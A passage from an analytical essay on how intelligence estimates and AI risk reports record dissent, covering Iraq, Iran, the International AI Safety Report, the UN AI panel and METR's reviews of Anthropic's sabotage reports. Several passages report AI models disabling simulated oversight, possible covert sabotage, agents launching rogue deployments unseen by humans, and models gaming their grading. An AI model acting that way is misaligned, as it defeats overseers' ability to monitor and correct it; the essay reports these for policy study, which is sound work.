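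None of this affects an argument that readers can check for themselves. For example, the Department of Energy's measurements of rocket tubes would have been just as good if its officials had been hostile to the CIA.

### Readers who choose the answer they like

An official who has already made up his mind may treat a dissent as permission to act on his view. The more agencies publish their positions, the easier it is to find one that agrees with him. Suppose six agencies answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 percent, so an official who wanted the wrong answer could usually find an agency to support it.

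Intelligence was certainly used selectively in the missile gap debate. Bird and Bird describe selective leaks of intelligence judgments and say opposition politicians used leaked information to discredit President Eisenhower's administration.

Printing only one view would not stop officials from using intelligence selectively. In 2002 President Bush chose the majority's view of Iraq's aluminum tubes and presented it as fact. Officials can also go outside the agencies for support, which makes it harder to find out what evidence they relied on. A recorded dissent may do nothing to stop selective use at the time, but it makes it easier to detect afterward, because Congress or a later inquiry can see which view an official chose, who held it and what the others thought.

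A different complaint is that estimates contain too little disagreement. Michael Rubin, a foreign policy analyst, argues in the Washington Examiner article *The intelligence community fails on Iran* (2026) that estimates get their authority from the claim that 18 agencies agree, although many know little about the subject. He gives the example of Coast Guard intelligence, which has little to contribute on bunkers under Iranian mountains. He concludes that estimates promote groupthink.

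Rubin is right that agreement from an agency with no expertise adds almost nothing. But an agency can abstain. The FBI's representative did so on all four missile estimates from 1960 to 1963 because the subject was outside the bureau's jurisdiction, and the board noted this in its record of who concurred. Wider use of abstentions would answer much of Rubin's criticism, and readers would no longer have to guess which agencies had examined the evidence.

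Rubin also thinks the Council politicizes estimates by giving control of them to people with known policy preferences. Dissents partly remedy this because other agencies can object to a biased text, but they don't help if all the agencies share the bias.

### What a clear message is worth

Dissents make an estimate harder to read. Kissinger's complaint about the footnotes was fair, and a president with ten minutes to read it may prefer one answer. But an estimate without dissents can also be unclear.

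The September 1962 estimate on Soviet missiles in Cuba is an example. Smith admits that the text was "labored" and that it never stated outright that the Soviets probably would not put missiles there. He thinks its writers meant that the move was unlikely but so dangerous that the government should prepare for it. Despite the estimate's careful qualifications, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later wrote that it had ruled out the missiles "without reservation".

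Smith concludes that senior readers pay little attention to qualifications. If so, they are more likely to notice doubts in a separate statement with someone's name on it than doubts conveyed by a cautious tone. The Cuba estimate would have been clearer if it had given the agencies' view in one plain sentence and the opposing view of the director, John McCone, in another.

How much dissents reduce an estimate's clarity depends on how many there are and what they are about. One dissent on the main question makes little difference. Footnotes on most pages, as in some estimates of the mid-1960s, can hide an important disagreement among trivial ones.

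### The Venezuela memorandum

All four premises assume that people can disagree without losing their jobs. Recent events have put that assumption in doubt.

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that he claimed was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. In an April memorandum, which was not an NIE, the National Intelligence Council judged that the Maduro government probably did not have a policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States.

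The FBI accepted the main conclusion but dissented in part. Its analysts thought some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate to the United States and used them as proxies to serve the government's goals. This view was closer to the president's position but did not fully support it. Readers could see how far the FBI agreed and where it differed.

Gabbard, then the director, fired the Council's acting chair after the declassified memorandum became public (Price and Jalonick, 2026, *U.S. intel assessment*). Her office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence. Critics, including Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said analysts would now think their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

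Directors are entitled to choose their senior staff, and a biased chair would be a good reason for a change. But whatever Gabbard's motive was, the timing makes the critics' fear reasonable, because analysts can become more careful without knowing why someone lost a job. In *What They Want to Hear*, the former intelligence official Julia Curlee (2026) argues that intelligence officers are learning from firings and the loss of security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs.

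The rules on dissent could not have prevented this, because they protect agencies that disagree with the main text, and here the main text itself contained the unwelcome view. An official responsible for an estimate needs as much protection from its readers as a dissenter needs from the majority.

Fear also makes later dissents harder to interpret. If an agency sides with the White House against the others, readers can't tell whether it was convinced or frightened. Dissents that displease the White House become better evidence of sincerity, because agencies take a risk by writing them, but there will probably be fewer of them.

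### The warning about Iran

The firings did not completely silence the Council, as its February 2026 report on Iran showed. According to Price and Jalonick's two anonymous sources, the Council thought neither limited airstrikes nor a longer campaign was likely to bring a new government to power, even if the country's leaders died. It saw no opposition group strong or united enough to take over, and it expected the establishment to preserve continuity if Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei was killed.

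The United States and Israel began the war on February 28, and the opening attack killed Khamenei. On March 8 Iran's leading clerics chose his son to succeed him, much as the Council had expected. The public accounts don't show whether any agency dissented.

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* treats the war as a failure by the president, not by the agencies. It cites reports that several of Trump's advisers also rejected the idea that force would bring down the government. CIA director John Ratcliffe reportedly called it "farcical". Trump preferred the more optimistic case that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had brought to Washington. If these reports are right, Trump heard the objections, and a stronger, more prominently placed dissent would not have made much difference.

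Rubin, by contrast, accuses the Council of leaking its assessment for political reasons and claims that the agencies failed to foresee Iran's attacks on countries across the region. According to Just Security, the agencies warned of regional risks. While the assessments are secret, neither Rubin nor Just Security can show what each agency predicted, and outsiders can't determine who is right.

Just Security proposes that Congress receive a record of what the agencies believed before the use of force, including their confidence, the gaps in their information and any dissents. Lawmakers could then compare it with the administration's later claims. This is sensible because the dissent would also reach people who have not already decided to go to war. It would not force a president to heed the dissent, and Just Security doesn't claim it would.

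But a second reader has to receive the documents. Banco and Landay (2026) report in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that lawmakers briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from Gabbard's office after US forces intervened in Iran in June 2025, and again after US forces captured Maduro in January 2026. Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking.

Banco and Landay also report that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the Council in 2025, during a conflict between Gabbard's office and the agency. As a result, officials received fewer reports that combined the agencies' views. By November 2026 the CIA had resumed co-authoring some assessments.

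When an agency takes no part in an assessment, its silence doesn't even show that it tolerates the main text. Each assessment should therefore list the agencies that took part, abstained or stayed away, since "no agency dissented" could otherwise mean that the agency with the best evidence did not take part.

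## How official and company assessments of AI risk record disagreement today

The International AI Safety Report is more like a National Intelligence Estimate than any other document that advises governments on AI risk. One person is responsible for the text, and advisers who can't accept part of it have been able to record their objections in it. The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government asked Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, to chair the report. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

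### Who controls the text

A team of more than 30 people wrote the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A complete draft then went to senior advisers, civil society groups, companies such as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and an Expert Advisory Panel whose members represent more than 30 countries and international organizations. The writers and Bengio adopted suggestions "where appropriate", so companies could comment on a text about their own products but could not insist on changes.

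The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The chair has the final say on its scope, writers and exact wording. The chair tries to get the panel members to agree, and decides if they can't. Members then see a nearly final version, and those who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Sherman Kent would have recognized this arrangement, in which the chair has the final say but isn't supposed to silence the panel. The rules formally covered only the interim version and the first full edition. But the UK government's page about the project, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still mentioned the option of noting dissenting views when officials updated it in July 2025, so the option probably remained available.

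The rules give the right to dissent only to panel members, not to the writers or senior advisers, who include well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

An intelligence estimate commits the director to its judgments. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the AI report, but according to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor. The disclaimer is reasonable for a summary of other people's research, but the report also contains judgments, such as that current AI systems lack the capabilities to escape human control, and readers can't tell which contributors would endorse them.

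### Ireland's objections

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) has a page headed "Differing views" after its conclusion. Only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used the page, adding two notes.

In the first, he objected that the report's general tone was too negative. The report acknowledged that the future of AI was not predetermined, but he thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could reduce the report's influence on policymakers. In the second, he asked future editions to cover the effects of AI on education, democracy and the supply of information, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

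The 1948 intelligence directive listed omissions and misleading emphasis as grounds for dissent, so both complaints would have been acceptable under it. But neither refers to a particular judgment, so a reader can't tell which sentences Seoighe thought were wrong, or whether he considered any of the risks less likely than the report indicated.

The contents pages of the next two editions list no section for differing views. But the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), states that its contributors continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". The statement does not identify who disagreed with whom.

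It is also unclear whether the United States took part in the latest edition. The 2025 panel included a nominee from the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 list of countries omits the United States. That list follows the word "including", so it may be incomplete. If the United States did not take part, the absence of a US objection doesn't mean that it agreed.

### "Some experts" and "others"

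The 2026 edition usually reports disagreement as what "some" experts think and what "others" think. One example is its treatment of loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all.

According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others consider such catastrophes implausible, either because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because they think monitoring will catch and prevent dangerous behavior. Bengio and colleagues cite six references for the first view and four for the second.

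A reader therefore learns that there are two camps and can identify some of their members from the references. But the number of references doesn't show how many experts are in each camp, and the passage gives no probabilities, so "plausible" could mean a chance of 1 percent or 40 percent.

A summary box at the start of the section makes the disagreement harder to interpret. It contrasts experts who find loss of control implausible with experts who think it likely enough to "merit attention", given how severe it could be. Two people who both put the chance at 2 percent could end up on opposite sides because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. One would call 2 percent implausible, while the other would consider it well worth preparing for.

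Different evidence should also sway each kind of skeptic. If AI systems began to work reliably without supervision for months, skeptics who think AI will never have the necessary capabilities should reconsider. Those who trust monitoring would have less reason to, but they should worry if the systems learned to evade the monitors. The passage groups both kinds of skeptic together, much as a simple count of agencies grouped the Department of Energy with the CIA on Iraq's nuclear program.

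Bengio and colleagues explain that the dispute is about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it. These topics cover almost everything anyone could disagree about, but the rest of their section examines each in detail. For example, they report that models had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory tests, but still failed at longer tasks and could not reliably complete key steps needed to copy themselves to new computers. An official could learn from the section which developments to watch, so it is quite good as an analysis of alternatives, though it is a poor record of who disagrees.

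The section on jobs is clearer. Some economists expect new work to offset the jobs that AI eliminates, while others expect much lower employment and wages. Bengio and colleagues trace much of this dispute to whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear, and an official can look for evidence on both questions.

In the executive summary, the paragraph on jobs describes the split among economists, but the paragraph on loss of control doesn't mention that experts disagree about how likely the scenario is. It states that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks but are improving. The summary of the 2024 interim version was better, stating that researchers debated the likelihood of such scenarios and attributing many of the differences to expectations about how fast AI would advance and how well society would respond.

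### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) established a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and Bengio co-chairs it with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that governments wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative and logistical support and not influence what it wrote.

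The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is supposed to document scientific disagreements as well as help reach consensus, though the United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) describes it as a mechanism for reaching consensus. The panel's first publication, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July.

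Its disclaimer describes the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning not unanimous. The opening pages list all 40 members but don't identify who disagreed or about what, and the executive summary doesn't mention any question that divided the members.

A disclaimer like this protects the members but does little for readers, because it would be equally accurate if each member disliked one minor sentence or if 15 of them rejected the same central finding.

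The two reports can also seem to contradict each other when they don't. The UN panel's summary warns that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks may lead to catastrophe. The February report's summary states that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. Both can be true, because the UN panel's warning is about the tools for controlling AI, while the February statement is about what AI could do when the report was written. Kent worried about the same problem in estimates whose text and dissents answered different questions.

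Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the February report and are members of the UN panel.

The publicity for the UN report was more confident than the report's disclaimer. In a United Nations press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technology, described the report's findings on inequality as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report had not settled how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Naming the members who disagreed would be one way to show that they were free to disagree.

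Before the UN created the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed an advisory council that could attach dissenting notes to the panel's reports. This resembled the practice in intelligence estimates, but the council could also have changed a report's wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. In a council of 30, for example, 20 members could have removed a judgment that the scientists believed was correct. The notes would then have recorded the views of the outvoted council members but not those of the scientists, who might have been the most important dissenters. The panel ultimately had full discretion over the contents of its first report.

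### The climate panel's method

The main alternative to the intelligence model is that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which governments approve the summary. Scientists write a long assessment and draft a summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line and try to reach consensus on each sentence, with the scientists present to keep it consistent with the full assessment. A government that still objects can ask to have its view recorded, but delegates usually change or delete the sentence instead. The authors reflect disagreement among scientists by reporting lower confidence when the evidence conflicts, usually without naming the people on each side.

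This method makes it hard for governments to disown the summary later, because they have all accepted its wording. That would help if countries wanted to negotiate an AI agreement based on shared findings. The drawback is that any determined government can weaken a sentence, and people who read only the final summary can't see what the delegates took out. Under the approach used for US intelligence estimates, the director can keep the clear sentence and print the objection next to it.

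Line-by-line approval also takes time. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, AI systems could handle tasks three to eight times as long after a year's delay for governments to approve the text.

### An outside review of a company's risk report

The closest parallel to a dissent with an agency's name on it comes from the AI industry. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that its models might covertly work against the people relying on them. It published the report with two reviews, one by an internal team and the other by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

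METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's assessment and accepted its main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but disagreed with part of the reasoning. METR thought that Opus 4 could, in theory, be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that wouldn't be obvious from Anthropic's tests. "Instinctual" presumably refers to harmful tendencies that influence a model's behavior without appearing as an explicit plan.

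METR still considered this unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4. It added that the disagreement had slightly reduced its confidence in the report's conclusion. This was a partial dissent, like the Department of Energy's on Iraq's aluminum tubes, but much more informative than Energy's one sentence in the Key Judgments. Readers could see which step METR rejected, why it accepted the conclusion anyway, and how much the problem mattered.

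Anthropic responded to both reviews in its announcement of the report. The authors largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and they thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the differences. They published without waiting for consensus, which was the right decision because the reviews had already made the disagreements visible.

A later review contained a more serious objection. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. It relied on newer evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence, because a company might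 not announce that it had automated its own research. But readers at least know that the conclusion depends on evidence Anthropic had not presented.

Outside reviewers can also help when a company keeps part of its report secret. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of another Anthropic sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and discussed the redactions in the public version. It found the evidence generally clear but questioned the strength of the reasoning in several places. Readers of the 2002 white paper on Iraq had no independent reviewer who had seen the classified estimate and could comment publicly on what the paper left out.

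One limit of these reviews is that reviewers depend on the company for access, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. Some of METR's earlier agreements gave companies the right to approve certain evaluation reports, but the companies covered by its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no such right. METR called this a meaningful improvement but cautioned that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability. Another limit is that a review is a separate document, so an official who receives only the company's report may never see it.

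### How the documents compare

| Document | Owner of the text | Who may dissent | Do readers learn who dissented? | Does dissent reach the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Estimate | Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Yes, by agency | Often, but public versions may omit it |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | Members of the Expert Advisory Panel, under the 2024 rules | Yes in 2024, by name and country; later editions list no section for dissents | Not in 2024, when it came after the conclusion |
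| UN panel's preliminary report | The panel | Members need not endorse every point | Not from the disclaimer | No |
| Climate panel's summary for policymakers | Governments approve it; scientists draft it | Governments | They can if a government asks to have its view recorded | Usually as changed wording |
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report | Anthropic | Reviewers, in separate documents | Yes | In METR's own summary |

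The two international reports draw on far more experts than a company report with two reviews, but they show less about how any of those experts disagree with the text. An official who read both kinds of report would get a broad survey of the research from the international reports and a precise objection from the company report, but these would address different questions.

### No public intelligence estimate on AI

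There appears to be no public National Intelligence Estimate on advanced AI, no public request from Congress for one, and no detailed proposal to report AI risk as an estimate. This is only weak evidence that no such estimate or request exists, because most recent estimates are classified and Congress can make requests in the classified parts of intelligence bills.

A US House intelligence bill included a section on a National Intelligence Estimate of China's advances in biotechnology. Members of Congress have publicly proposed other measures on AI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a provision in the annual defense bill for a Pentagon committee on the military implications of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks. With Honor (2026), a veterans'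 political organization, lists a proposal to add an assessment of China's progress toward such AI to the annual report on the Chinese military. Neither proposal would produce a National Intelligence Estimate, so the legal duty to include the views of dissenting intelligence agencies would not apply.

The Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand publicly warned in 2026 that the most advanced AI models would be capable of large-scale cyberattacks within months, according to The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* A joint warning can get people to act quickly, but it is not an intelligence estimate.

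Ordinary intelligence estimates would also be a poor fit for much of the problem, because they cover foreign developments. The UN panel reports that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The agencies could estimate how quickly Chinese companies will catch up, or how foreign hackers might use American models. But an estimate would not normally cover whether an American company can control its own most advanced model.

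## What an AI risk estimate with attributed dissents would look like

The successes and failures of intelligence estimates suggest six rules for reporting disagreement about AI risk:

1. Attribute every dissent. The 2002 white paper on Iraq reduced the objection of two agencies to "some believe", so readers couldn't tell that the government's main centrifuge experts were among the doubters.
2. Say which premise the dissent rejects. The Department of Energy agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program but rejected the main evidence for it. A count of five agencies against one hides this.
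3. Give each party's likelihood and confidence separately. In 2007 the CIA's director was virtually certain that a Syrian reactor was part of a weapons program, but President Bush heard "low confidence" and decided against a strike.
4. Keep the dissent, with its meaning intact, in every shorter version. INR's "at least a limited effort" became "at most" a limited one in the president's one-page summary.
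5. State what evidence would change each view. INR did not say what would have convinced it that Iraq had a nuclear program, although UN inspectors were about to return there.
6. Disclose interests and shared sources. The Air Force's missile forecasts suited its budget, and the DIA repeated a measurement that the CIA had got wrong.

The rules are easy to apply to a dispute about aluminum tubes, but AI disputes are often vaguer, so a real one would be a useful test.

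### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI helps researchers build better AI, the better AI can help them build the next version sooner. Governments would then have less time to respond to each advance. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, some observers think the use of AI in research is a sign that full automation is coming, while others consider it a mundane extension of existing software tools.

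The evidence is much better now, but people use it to answer at least four different questions:

- Do engineers produce more code? In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.
- Are employees more productive? Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict test. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI and employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely.
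- Is research faster than it would be without AI? In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026).
- Are models improving faster than they used to? METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk reports, thinks Anthropic's are.

The answer to the first question can be large even if the answer to the third is small. If coding takes 30 percent of the time in a research project and AI makes coding five times as fast, the project takes 76 percent as long as before, a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

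### What METR found at Anthropic

A small METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until late October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speedup.

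These figures don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast". METR compared the present with the past, while Anthropic compared the present with a hypothetical present without AI. If the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the rise, the rate without that extra help would be 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the rate rose only to 1.3, and about 2.1 if it rose to 3. The true effect of AI may be somewhat larger, because researchers were already using it during the earlier period.

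The estimate also depends on the choice of data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident, however, that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change.

The public version of Anthropic's August report left out some of the uncertainty in the private version. It put the effect of AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a true figure above two seemed plausible. The public version disclosed that Anthropic had become less confident in its judgment, but METR still thought it understated the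 acceleration overall. Under the fourth rule, the public version would have kept the sentence about a figure above two.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that members of METR's team also disagreed with each other, but does not say who disagreed or about what. Brinsa writes that "most" of the staff who worked on the assessment supported the figure of two. This is the same problem as "most analysts" in 2002, and METR could fix it by letting the staff who did not support the figure write a paragraph.

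### What Google DeepMind found

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

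The steady index is striking because the lab's use of AI had grown so quickly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures from the lab's safety report on Argon. The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters of the work rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but about 88 percent of all changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

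In an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. This may not be a reversal, though it sounds like one. If new ideas are getting harder to find, the lab might have slowed to two-thirds of its usual pace without AI. AI that makes research 1.5 times as fast would bring the lab back to its usual pace, so its index would show no acceleration even though AI was a major factor. The lab had also released three more models before the interview.

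The term "recursive self-improvement" also causes confusion. The News International uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, reserves it for models that redesign themselves independently, and says the technology is still far from that. He calls today's use of AI to design parts of other models a precursor. 鲍 reports his remarks in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. Someone could accept Kavukcuoglu's claim under the first meaning and reject it under the second.

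### Two accounts of what drives progress

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. If so, faster researchers could have a large effect, because researchers produce the algorithms. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab whose AI proposes ten times as many ideas still needs computers to test them. Kaplan's argument therefore supports one premise of the case for a speed-up, that research matters more than hardware, but doesn't establish how much of the research AI is doing.

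In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers verifiable tasks, and METR is unsure how far it applies to messier work. The three researchers and METR may therefore agree about the benchmarks but disagree about what follows from them.

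### A specimen

The example below applies the six rules to this dispute. The chair and the chair's judgment are invented to illustrate the format. The other positions come from public statements.

> **ILLUSTRATION ONLY. Nobody named here has approved this text.**
>
> **Question.** Is research at the leading AI companies at least 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI?
>
> **Main judgment (the chair).** It probably is. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and attributes most of the increase to AI. The chair's confidence is low because this evidence comes from one company.
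>
> **Dissent (Google DeepMind).** The lab found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI writes most of its code. It rejects the premise that more AI-written code means faster progress. Its chief has since called AI's help a major factor in recent gains. The lab stated no likelihood or confidence level.
>
> **Partial dissent (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan).** They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but reject the inference from progress on verifiable tasks to progress on open-ended research. They stated no likelihood or confidence level.
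>
> **Interests and sources.** Anthropic and Google sell AI. METR depends on Anthropic for data and access.
>
> **Indicators.**
> - If Google DeepMind's index accelerates without extra computing power, that would support the main judgment.
> - If Anthropic's rate of improvement drops back when measured on new, harder benchmarks, that would support the dissent.
> - If AI completes open-ended research projects that outside experts rate as highly as human work, that would weaken the partial dissent.

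The two "not stated" entries would show the chair what to ask. The chair would also notice that Google DeepMind's finding doesn't quite answer the question, because it compares the lab with its own past. The chair should therefore ask how fast the lab thinks it would have moved without AI. If the lab says "much more slowly", it is no longer dissenting.

Google DeepMind and the three researchers wrote for other purposes, so the specimen's account of which premises they reject is inferred. In a real estimate they would write their own paragraphs, because a chair who wrote for them could make an opponent's case look weaker than it is.

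Anthropic's August report, METR's assessment and the many commentaries on that assessment all depend heavily on Anthropic's data, so they don't count as independent judgments, just as the four agencies' views on Iraq's tubes didn't.

Interests are harder to interpret than the specimen's short entry suggests. Sekhon called recursive self-improvement the core investment case for the industry's spending, and admitted that revenue did not yet support that spending. 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day after its spending plans alarmed investors. Executives therefore have a reason to emphasize AI's contribution. The lab's October finding went against that interest, which makes it more credible. But a company may also want to report little acceleration, because a higher figure could bring new safety obligations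 or regulation.

Good indicators will be difficult to maintain. Anthropic lowered its confidence in August because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models scored too well for the tests to register further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Real work is a better test for the third indicator. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether the models could automate that work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) conclude "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief*. Repeating the exercise every few months with new tasks would show whether the gap is closing.

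### Takeover within three years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*, 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

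An estimate could easily attribute this view and state its premise. The third rule is harder to follow, because "high" could mean 10 percent to someone thinking about catastrophe and 70 percent to someone thinking about the weather. The chair would have to ask Christiano for a number and for a definition of "takeover", since the word could cover anything from AI agents briefly escaping control on one company's computers to AI agents permanently controlling a country.

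Evidence that both sides interpret the same way is much harder to find. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. Someone who fears a takeover can see this as an early stage of one. A skeptic can accept the finding but stress the word "minimal", because starting a small rogue deployment is far easier than keeping it running against people who are trying to stop it.

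Good behavior is just as ambiguous. A skeptic may be reassured when a model passes a safety test, while someone more worried may answer that a deceptive model would pass it too. That answer could be right, but it resembles the CIA's dismissal, as a cover story, of Iraq's claim that its aluminum tubes were for rockets. Anyone who gives it should have to say what result would reassure them.

Even if the two sides interpreted new evidence in the same way, they could disagree for a long time. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a takeover at 40 percent and another at 1 percent. They then learn something that both consider twice as likely if a takeover is coming as if one is not. The first expert moves to 57 percent and the second to 2 percent. The second would need about six such discoveries in all to reach 40 percent.

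The outcome would come too late to help and might not settle much. After a takeover, there might be nobody left to correct the estimate. Three years without one would not refute the expert who said 40 percent, since that forecast gave a 60 percent chance of no takeover. The expert who said 1 percent gave that outcome a 99 percent chance, so it would favor the second expert by only 0.99/0.6, or 1.65 to 1. A reader who had trusted them equally should then be about 62 percent sure that the second had the better forecast.

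The format can still help if the chair breaks the question into steps that people can check sooner. The two experts could each estimate the chance that, within six months, an outside evaluator will find an agent that ran unnoticed for a week, or that a company will try and fail to remove a dangerous behavior from a model. The chair should choose events on which their forecasts differ widely, because readers would learn almost nothing about which expert to trust from an event that both consider 90 percent likely.

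Officials may not need to settle the dispute before acting. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.5 percent, both experts' estimates are high enough to justify it. The disagreement would matter if the threshold were 20 percent, because only one of the estimates is above that.

### Who may dissent, and who decides

The right to dissent from an intelligence estimate belongs to a few agencies that were established before the estimate was requested. There is no equivalent group for AI risk, and an estimate can't print the opinions of all the thousands of researchers, companies, government institutes and campaign groups that have one.

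Before drafting begins, a government could publish a list of who may have a dissent printed. It might include the government's AI testing institute, the companies that train the most capable models, a few outside evaluators, and researchers nominated by scientific academies. Choosing them in advance would avoid the main problem with Team B, whose members were chosen partly for their known views. Everyone else could send comments, which the chair would have to read but would not have to print. Bodies on the list could abstain from questions they know little about. Whoever draws up the list would still have a lot of power, so the government should publish the reasons for its choices.

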